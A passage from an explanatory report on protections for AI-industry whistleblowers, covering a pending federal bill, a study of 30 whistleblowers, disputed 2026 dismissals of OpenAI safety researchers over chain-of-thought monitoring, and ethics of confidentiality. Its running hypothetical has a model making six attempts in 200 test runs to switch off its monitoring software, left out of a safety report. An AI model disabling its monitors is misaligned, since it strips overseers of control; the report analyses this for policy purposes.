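3. a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

A reasonable belief would be enough. The report could go to a manager, a colleague with the power to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

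The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the 1989 law for government employees, so courts have experience with it. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied it to a police chief who had warned that her force was too small to keep parks and roads safe. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In case B, the model is already in use, so any harm could come soon. The employee could cite the six attempts as evidence of how likely it is. Seriousness might be his weakest point, because switching off monitoring software hurts nobody unless the model then does something worse.

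The employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, he could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If he won, he would get his job back with the same seniority, double his lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration.

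Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Department of Labor before going to court. The bill borrows the procedure for these complaints from an aviation safety law that gives workers 90 days to file. Unless lawmakers change this, someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim, even though the bill allows up to six years, and sometimes up to ten, to go to court.

### Proposed repairs

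Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to amend it. They object most clearly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The words would require the employee to show both that the danger was real and that the company had dealt with it badly. In case B, the company could say that adding a second monitoring system was an appropriate response, and the employee may have no way of knowing whether that system works. No comparable federal law has this extra test, and courts could take years to settle what it means. Deleting the words seems an easy improvement, because the danger must already be substantial and specific.

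They would also add breaches of state AI laws. As written, the bill wouldn't cover an employee's disclosure that a company had broken SB 53. If the company had issued a misleading report, the employee would have to argue that the report also broke a federal law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers or investors.

The bill has another gap for outside evaluators. It would forbid METR to punish its own staff, but it wouldn't forbid OpenAI to punish them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person or organisation that has access to a company's private AI systems or safety information under a written agreement. Similar gaps have weakened other laws. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress protected whistleblowers at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 or so cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress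 added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law also covered contractors' staff.

Double back pay might not be enough if it leaves out equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer earning that much spent a year out of work, doubling only her salary would roughly replace what she lost. Doubling her equity as well would give her about $1.1 million. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as pay, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include them explicitly.

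They also want to bar companies from discouraging reports, as Rule 21F-17 does. The bill would stop a company from using an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still ask everyone to sign an NDA that seems to prohibit such reports, and many people would believe it. Such a ban is probably the most useful change for the employee in case B, who has to decide whether to speak before any court has looked at his contract.

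Other proposals cover proof and penalties, including a 90-day presumption of retaliation like California's, court orders that let people keep their jobs during a case, and fines per violation of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison. Large fines make sense when a company has billions at stake, but the prison terms could lose the bill votes and might rarely be used, as Gitau and colleagues expect.

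Finally, they would protect people who go public if official channels have failed, would be futile or would lead to retaliation, or if the danger is imminent and serious. They describe this as unprecedented in the United States. Most laws for private companies do lack such protection, but the 1989 law can protect government employees who talk to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. The Grassley bill uses that law's test for danger but, unlike that law, does not leave whistleblowers free to choose whom they tell.

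One reason for the difference is that a journalist who receives the full log from case B may publish prompts that help attackers, whereas an agency can keep them confidential. The EU addresses much of this risk by requiring people to try the authorities first unless the danger is urgent. Congress could also require whistleblowers to leave out details that the public doesn't need, but none of the main proposals does this.

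### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill had broad support but had not become law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, according to The Legal 500, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

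Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version had not reached markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the final defence bill. The push that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes was for limits on chip exports to China. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again in the new Congress.

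Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 of the 100 Senate seats they would need at least four Republican votes, because opponents can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60. Three Republicans sponsored the 2025 bill. President Trump could also veto a bill. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. Whistleblower protection may still have better prospects than most AI bills, because it doesn't require companies to slow down or get permission for anything.

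Another bill could change what employees can report. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If a weaker federal rule replaced SB 53's ban on misleading statements, the employee in case B might no longer have a breach to report. If the federal rule were just as strict, he would be reporting a breach of federal law, and the Grassley bill would cover his report without the amendment on state laws. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people more.

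### Case B under each law

The table shows whether each law would protect the employee in case B, assuming he works where that law applies and reasonably believes the safety report is misleading.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside safety group | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret immunity | Not needed | Yes, in confidence, but only from trade secret claims | No | No |
| SEC rules | Not under Rule 21F-17 | Yes, if he tells the SEC that investors may have been misled | No | No |
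| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes, with an exception for trade secrets | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes: Attorney General or a federal authority | No | No |
| New York labour law | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to alert the employer | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes, if the omission may breach EU rules | Doubtful, unless he meets the conditions for going public | Only if authorities fail to act, can't be relied on, or the danger is imminent or obvious |
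| British law | Yes | Yes, if the regulator's official remit fits | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions |
| Grassley bill (not in force) | Yes | Yes, including Congress, if he suspects a breach of federal law or a badly handled danger | No | No |

If he can report only a danger and no breach of the law, section 1102.5 and the SEC rules do not protect him for telling a manager or a regulator. Whether SB 53 does depends on his job and on whether the danger is catastrophic. The trade secret immunity would not apply either, because it requires a suspected breach. He would then be protected from retaliation for telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, but he might still face a trade secret claim over the documents. SB 53's ban on contracts that silence employees should help him against that claim, but no court has yet decided how SB 53 and trade secret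 law interact.

None of the American laws in the table protects him if he goes to an outside safety group. Yet such a group may be better able than a prosecutor's office to tell whether 6 attempts in 200 runs is alarming. He could ask it general questions without revealing anything confidential. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put such questions to independent experts anonymously. He could also hire a lawyer, show them the evidence under the trade secret immunity, and have them approach an agency.

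### People with no employer

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers to punish people who report problems, so they do little for the researcher in case A. She can write to California's Attorney General to warn that her trick lets developers stay under the computing threshold in SB 53, but the letter might leak, or the office might not know what to do with it.

A person who tests a public chatbot without permission has less legal protection. Because he doesn't work for the company, neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill would treat a ban or a lawsuit as retaliation. The EU directive covers only information that people acquire through work. He has to rely on the company's own safe harbour, if it has one.

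Congress is considering an official place to send such findings. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme under which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would collect reports of AI flaws and support a national database. That could save people from guessing whom to warn. But a voluntary programme wouldn't require developers to fix anything, and the summary mentions no protection for people who send reports.

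### People on work visas

Many engineers at American AI companies hold visas that depend on their employer, such as the H-1B. An engineer who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Under the Grassley bill she could have to wait 180 days before going to court, so her permission to stay might run out four months before she could sue. She could pursue the case from abroad, but an order giving her the job back would help her little if she no longer had a visa that let her work.

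Her employer could also punish her without dismissing her, by declining to renew her visa petition or no longer supporting her application for permanent residence. The bill forbids discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment, which may cover this, but it doesn't mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues would have it explicitly forbid this kind of retaliation. They would also let people who show credible evidence of retaliation stay in the country and work for up to two years from when they file a complaint, renewable while the complaint is pending. Some people might file weak complaints just to stay longer, but they would need documents showing both their report and what the employer did afterwards.

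## What has happened to insiders who spoke or shared information?

Whatever the law says, the employee in case B needs some idea of how likely his company is to punish him for speaking. Researchers have studied whistleblowers in other industries, but AI has had only a few public cases. In the most prominent one, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why.

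### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. About half involved companies, and nearly all the rest involved governments. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about it.

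At least 17 of the 30 people in the study (57 percent) suffered retaliation. The evidence was unclear for three others, so the share could be as high as 67 percent. Most of the study's other ranges also reflect missing information. The most common forms of retaliation were harassment (27 to 37 percent) and unjust dismissal (20 to 30 percent). Four people received death threats.

The employee in case B can't treat 57 percent as his own chance of being punished, because the lists contain famous cases, and punishment probably helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them are punished. If journalists cover one in ten of the punished employees but only one in 100 of the others, they will write about ten employees who were punished and nine who weren't. The punishment rate in those stories would be about 53 percent, while the rate among all 1,000 employees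 would be 10 percent.

The sample also includes only people whose reports had some effect. This could make the retaliation figure too low, because a company that punishes someone early enough may stop the report from having an effect. The bias towards famous cases is probably stronger, but nobody has measured either bias. With only 30 cases, chance alone could also move a figure like 57 percent by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

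Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of the whistleblowers, helped those of 17 to 30 percent, and made little difference to the rest. Erin Brockovich, who blew the whistle on the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a clean-water campaigner. Few whistleblowers become that famous, so the share of all whistleblowers who benefit is likely to be lower. The share whose careers suffer may be higher, because people whose reports come to nothing can be seen as troublemakers and never be publicly vindicated.

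At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have moral reasons for reporting. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. These figures may overstate moral motives, because whistleblowers have an interest in describing themselves as principled and people who compile lists of notable whistleblowers may prefer those they admire. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered.

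Moral motives are probably common among people who report, but that doesn't mean strong morals distinguish them from people who stay silent. A colleague with the same convictions and a large mortgage may have said nothing, and a sample of people who reported would not include him.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside it. Selection probably distorts the 83 percent figure more than any other, because when a manager fixes a problem after one email, the employee has no reason to go further and no journalist hears about it. The general shift from internal to external reporting is more credible, because a separate study that didn't focus on famous cases also found it. Many whistleblowers also doubted that anyone would act on their report, which would explain why they tried someone else.

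Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. The number may be low because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. Beri and Baker also suspect that stress affected people's decisions. In the pharmaceutical study, half of the whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

### Voicing an opinion

An AI company may react differently to an insider who voices an opinion than to one who passes on confidential material. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had all publicly voiced strong opinions. On 10 September 2026, Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The next day, Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but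 very happy to be able to say so.

Jasmine Wang had signed an open letter in July that called for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes her count of 1,386 signatories and her guess that they made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading AI companies. If signing the letter had been enough to get people dismissed, OpenAI would probably have dismissed more than three. This is only weak evidence that opinions played no part, because a company could also single out its most visible critics.

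Other insiders left publicly, including Jacob Coxon, David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh. Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October and criticised its approach to risk, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

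Coxon's warning spread widely, and lawmakers noticed it. Afterwards the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, although the Hugging Face attack had already put them under pressure. Coxon had been shaken by METR's published report on that attack, so he could cite evidence that was already public and didn't have to reveal any of his own.

A company has less leverage over someone who has already resigned, as Kokotajlo had in 2024, than over an employee who wants to criticise it and keep their job.

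### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute grew out of work on monitoring AI models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author.

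The fullest public account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, also published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to use these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel and helped write a similar proposal inside the company. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the internal proposal before sharing it with him.

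Korbak also had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt. METR had brought Greenblatt in to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. The two talked on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three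 into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

### What the three researchers say

All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used "unsanctioned channels" to talk to a third party. He and Balesni also say company leaders cited the disappearing messages. Korbak considers such messages a basic security precaution used throughout Silicon Valley.

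Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She says IT didn't, and her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

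In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Korbak believed he was following company policy when he talked to the evaluators. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation.

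The letter asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety assessors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers continue talking openly with outside safety groups. It also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with those groups.

### What OpenAI says

OpenAI replied on 9 October. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, along with "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it would continue to be very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public argument would resolve anything.

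An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI described a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

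OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrecy. In October, prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express). A company that suspects a leak can't learn much from automatically deleted messages, and neither side can use them to prove they were harmless.

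### What remains unknown

OpenAI and the researchers agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to an outside safety researcher. Beyond that, the public doesn't know:

- what sensitive information, if any, the three mishandled;
- which rules OpenAI thinks they broke, and how clear those rules were at the time;
- whether colleagues who used Signal in the same way kept their jobs;
- who gave The Information its details about Astra.

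The third of these would help most in judging whether safety advocacy played a part. Researchers who worry about safety are more likely than other staff to talk to outside safety groups, so many of the people OpenAI caught could be safety advocates even if it punished only careless handling of information. It would look worse for OpenAI if colleagues who had used Signal for ordinary business had received only a warning.

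OpenAI may also have had a sound case against one of the three and a poor one against another. Balesni later wrote that part of him wished it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. Under this third possibility, OpenAI neither uncovered a serious breach nor set out to punish critics.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was serious enough for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

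The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop outside assessors, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four, including METR and Apollo Research. This is better evidence of its intentions than the October statement, because a company can easily say that it agrees with its critics. But an outside assessor may still struggle to use what employees say. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

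### Aschenbrenner and earlier warnings

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team studying how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the same team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what the company thought they had leaked.

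Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes he was actually fired for taking concerns about the company's security to the board. He had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi summarised this account and warned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

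Like Balesni and Korbak, Aschenbrenner had raised concerns inside the company and then lost his job after an inquiry into contact with outsiders. But he says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong. Outsiders can therefore at least discuss whether sharing a brainstorming document deserved dismissal. They can't do the same for Balesni and Korbak, because nobody has described the breach.

Other OpenAI staff shared Aschenbrenner's worries about security. Five people told The Indian Express that employees had complained to leaders for years that outsiders could easily obtain the company's technical secrets. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. These complaints make it more plausible that Aschenbrenner's concerns were sincere, but they don't explain why he lost his job, since many others apparently raised similar concerns with no public report that OpenAI punished them.

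OpenAI also dismissed an executive in early 2026, and the reason is disputed too. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because a company can have a genuine complaint about someone's conduct and also want to get rid of a critic.

### The cases side by side

The table follows the insiders' own accounts of what they shared. OpenAI says that Balesni, Korbak and Wang all mishandled sensitive information.

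| Insider | What they shared | With whom | Obligation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | A brainstorming document he considered harmless | Three outside researchers | Employee confidentiality | Dismissed for alleged leaking |
| Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | A proposal on monitoring models, without company secrets | Greenblatt | Employee confidentiality; he says OpenAI authorised the contact | Dismissed |
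| Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Messages about the Hugging Face investigation, with nothing he considered confidential | METR and Greenblatt | Employee confidentiality; he was the official technical contact | Dismissed |
| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Nothing; she opened an executive's email by mistake | Nobody | Rules on access to sensitive information | Dismissed |
| Two OpenAI employees, before July 2026 | A warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests | Executives | None that forbade an internal warning | Executives reportedly said the tests had to move fast; effect on the two not public |
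| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | An opinion about the danger of the AI race | The public | Confidentiality, which an opinion doesn't breach | Resigned by choice; lawmakers took notice |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Criticism of the company's approach to risk | The public | Confidentiality, which an opinion doesn't breach | Resigned by choice |

Of these people, the two employees who warned executives are the most similar to the employee in case B, who has a specific test result that contradicts a published report, but even they are not a close match. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, they gave their warning months before the Hugging Face attack. The warning apparently changed little, although the attack later suggested that they had been right to worry.

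On these accounts, four people in the table lost their jobs after disputes over information, and nobody was dismissed simply for publishing an opinion. Seven rows are far too few to show that publishing opinions is safer than sharing information, and three of the four, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, had also published strong opinions.

### Deterrence and the people who stayed silent

Measuring how much the October dismissals deterred people would require knowing how many employees had something to report and kept quiet. Counting the people punished for speaking can give the wrong answer. Suppose 100 employees have evidence of risk. In the first year, 20 of them speak and the company punishes five. The next year, after hearing about those five, only four speak, all cautiously, and the company punishes nobody. The rate of retaliation has fallen from 25 percent to zero, but the number who stay silent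 has risen from 80 to 96.

The three dismissed researchers say the dismissals had this kind of effect. Korbak reports hearing from former colleagues who are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that staff won't tell auditors "what's really going on". The researchers are well placed to hear such things, but they have a stake in the dispute, and people who are frightened in the first few weeks may regain confidence later.

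Even so, the dismissals very likely had some effect. Suppose an employee with $2 million in unvested equity used to think he had a 1 percent chance of being fired for talking to an outside evaluator. If he now puts the chance at 5 percent, his expected loss rises from $20,000 to $100,000. He could raise his estimate even if OpenAI was fully justified in firing the three, because he doesn't know what they did and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

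A vague explanation therefore deters permitted conversations as well as leaks. If OpenAI said, for example, that it dismisses anyone who discusses model designs on Signal, staff could avoid that and still talk about other things. Anthropic was this specific in October, when it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model designs. The categories may be too broad, but employees can at least check them before speaking.

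Researchers could learn more from an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had ever held back a concern, repeated after an event like the October dismissals. Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing and said nothing, but found too little to publish. Even when people do speak, the public may not find out for years. Some OpenAI staff were warning about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and parts of that story became public only in November 2026.

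## When does evidence of danger outweigh a promise of confidentiality?

Some employees keep quiet out of fear, and others because they gave their word and think they should keep it, even where no court would make them. The employee in case B might feel that he was betraying people who trusted him even if a lawyer assured him that his NDA can't stop him from writing to a regulator.

### Why the promise binds, and where it stops

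The philosopher Sissela Bok's book on lying starts from the view that lies are wrong unless something justifies them. Her next book, *Secrets* (1982), makes no such assumption about secrecy, as its Kirkus review notes, because keeping a secret protects some people's freedom and restricts other people's. On this view, the employee's silence about the missing test is not wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends on its effects and on what he promised.

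Bok gave four reasons to respect confidentiality, which Lee, in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, summarises:

1. People need control over personal information to protect their privacy and safety.
2. Sharing secrets is a legitimate part of close relationships.
3. Someone who promises silence gives up part of their own freedom to act.
4. Professional confidentiality is useful to individuals and to society.

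The first two reasons give an AI company little claim to confidentiality, since it has no private life or close friends. The third applies fully. The employee chose to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company paid him and gave him access to its files partly because of that promise.

The fourth partly applies, because testers may record bad results more frankly if they trust their readers. But Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, observed that professions also invoke a duty of secrecy to support their claim to professional status. An AI company's motives for secrecy can be just as mixed.

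The third reason also suggests a limit to the promise. The employee could give up his own freedom to speak, but he had no right to give up other people's claims, such as the customers' claim not to be misled about safety. He also signed on his first day, thinking of ordinary business secrets, with no reason to expect that his silence would help keep a false statement in print. A promise is even less binding when a company obtains it by threatening to take away pay someone has already earned, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements.

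A promise can still matter when there is good reason to break it. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, calls this "moral residue", meaning that a person who was right to break a promise may still owe an apology or some other repair. She counts disloyalty as a separate wrong, because colleagues who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs. Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe their firm loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* contrasts the common view that they do with the reply that a job is only an exchange of labour for money. Employees owe their colleagues some care about how they speak out, whether or not they owe the firm loyalty.

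### De George's test: preventing harm

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when an employee may break confidence. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, lists his five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told their immediate superior about the threat and their objection to it, and has concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
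3. The employee has tried the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to others and their own safety make reasonable.
4. The employee has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that revealing the threat will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

On the usual reading, speaking is permissible if the first three conditions are met and a duty if all five are. Novakovic is stricter and requires good evidence even for speaking to be permissible. That seems right for accusations against a company, since a false accusation can hurt people who did nothing wrong.

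De George's test doesn't require anyone to have broken the law, which makes it useful for AI, where many of the feared dangers are legal. It works less well when the harm is uncertain. Suppose an employee has good grounds to think that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill 100,000 people. That is 100 deaths on average, but the model will almost certainly do no such harm, so it fails the first condition, which requires that it "will" do harm, if that word has its normal meaning.

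The fifth condition has the same flaw. A warning that halved the chance of the accident would save 50 lives on average, even though it would probably make no difference.

An obvious fix is to replace "will do harm" with "creates a serious risk of harm". But if risks are judged only by expected deaths, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight deaths, and almost anyone at an AI company could claim to have found such a risk. The fourth condition limits these claims, because nobody has evidence that would distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

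Impartial observers also disagree about much larger risks, so the employee in case B could not convince all of them that his company's model might kill people. He should make the narrower claim that the test file contradicts the safety report, because he could convince nearly all of them of that.

### Davis's objection: complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thought De George had misidentified the source of the duty. One of his main examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 Boisjoly warned that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. Managers overruled him, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Boisjoly then testified about what had happened. It was too late to prevent the harm, but most people still think he was right to testify.

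Davis argued that whistleblowers are usually involved in what they reveal, so their duty comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes him. He thought an employee must speak if they believe that the firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. This would also explain why people accept such serious harm to themselves, since few would ruin their careers to help strangers, but more might do so to avoid taking part in a wrong. A defender of De George can answer that Boisjoly's testimony could still make later flights safer.

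On Davis's account, the employee's job matters in case B. If he helped write the safety report, or maintains the monitoring software that customers think the model didn't interfere with, his work supports the false statement. If he sells subscriptions and found the file by accident, his part in the false statement is smaller, though he still earns money from sales the report may have encouraged.

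The complicity view has odd consequences for people who leave. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the view covers only current insiders, so it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden. It would exclude Kokotajlo too. An employee could also end his complicity by resigning and saying nothing, which would leave customers as misinformed as before.

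A third justification is that disclosure is right when it gives people more control over their own lives. A hospital that read the safety report might have chosen a different model if it had known about the test. This argument applies at almost any level of risk, because the hospital can judge for itself whether 6 attempts in 200 runs is too many.

All three views support correcting the report in case B because it may mislead people. They differ when a company is honest. Suppose the report had disclosed all six attempts, the release was legal, and the employee simply thought it reckless. De George could still support him if his evidence were good enough, and Davis could if releasing the model were seriously wrong, but customers would already have the information they needed to choose. He would also have no secret to reveal, so only the ban on criticising the company would prevent him from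 arguing in public that the disclosed risk was too high. That ban is much harder to defend than an NDA, because it keeps an argument from the public without protecting any information.

### What other professions do

Lawyers, therapists and engineers have all had to decide when danger to others outweighs a promise of confidentiality. Their codes protect confidentiality partly because people speak more freely to someone who won't repeat what they hear. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* warns that confidentiality can also have bad consequences, because people may come to distrust a profession that hides things the public has a right to know.

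The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. A substantial risk of such harm can meet this standard. In the official comment's example, a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, and the lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will become gravely ill.

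The exception for therapists grew out of a 1969 killing. A student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A dissenting judge objected that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and that therapists are poor at predicting violence.

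Engineers have the broadest exception. The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to put public safety first. If their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

| Profession | When confidentiality gives way | May or must? | Who can hear | Would it cover case B? |
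|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (model rules) | To prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | May | Anyone who needs to know to prevent it | Doubtful, unless a particular use of the model is clearly dangerous |
| Therapists (California) | A patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person | Must protect | Usually that person and the police | No, because nobody can say who is in danger |
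| Engineers (US society's code) | Someone overrules their judgement and endangers life or property | Must notify | Employer or client, and an appropriate authority | Probably, once managers refuse to act and if customers rely on the model for something dangerous |

Even a profession that allows exceptions to confidentiality may prefer that members keep a problem inside the organisation. Erika Stillabower, an ethics counsel at the D.C. Bar, tells lawyers who discover illegal conduct in an organisation they serve to go "up and not out", if necessary to its highest authority.

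A lawyer who ignores the rules can lose their licence, but AI researchers don't need one to work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, tells members in its code to report risks and accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary. But membership is voluntary, and the society's harshest penalty is expulsion. The engineers' code also has limited force, because many engineers in American industry work without a licence.

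A useful code for AI researchers would need a disclosure threshold that depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, because a rule that applied only when deaths were certain or victims identifiable would miss most of the risks people worry about. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers one possible wording, which would protect staff of a future government project who have a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That test alone is very generous, since even a tiny reduction in risk would count, so a code should also require evidence that another expert could check.

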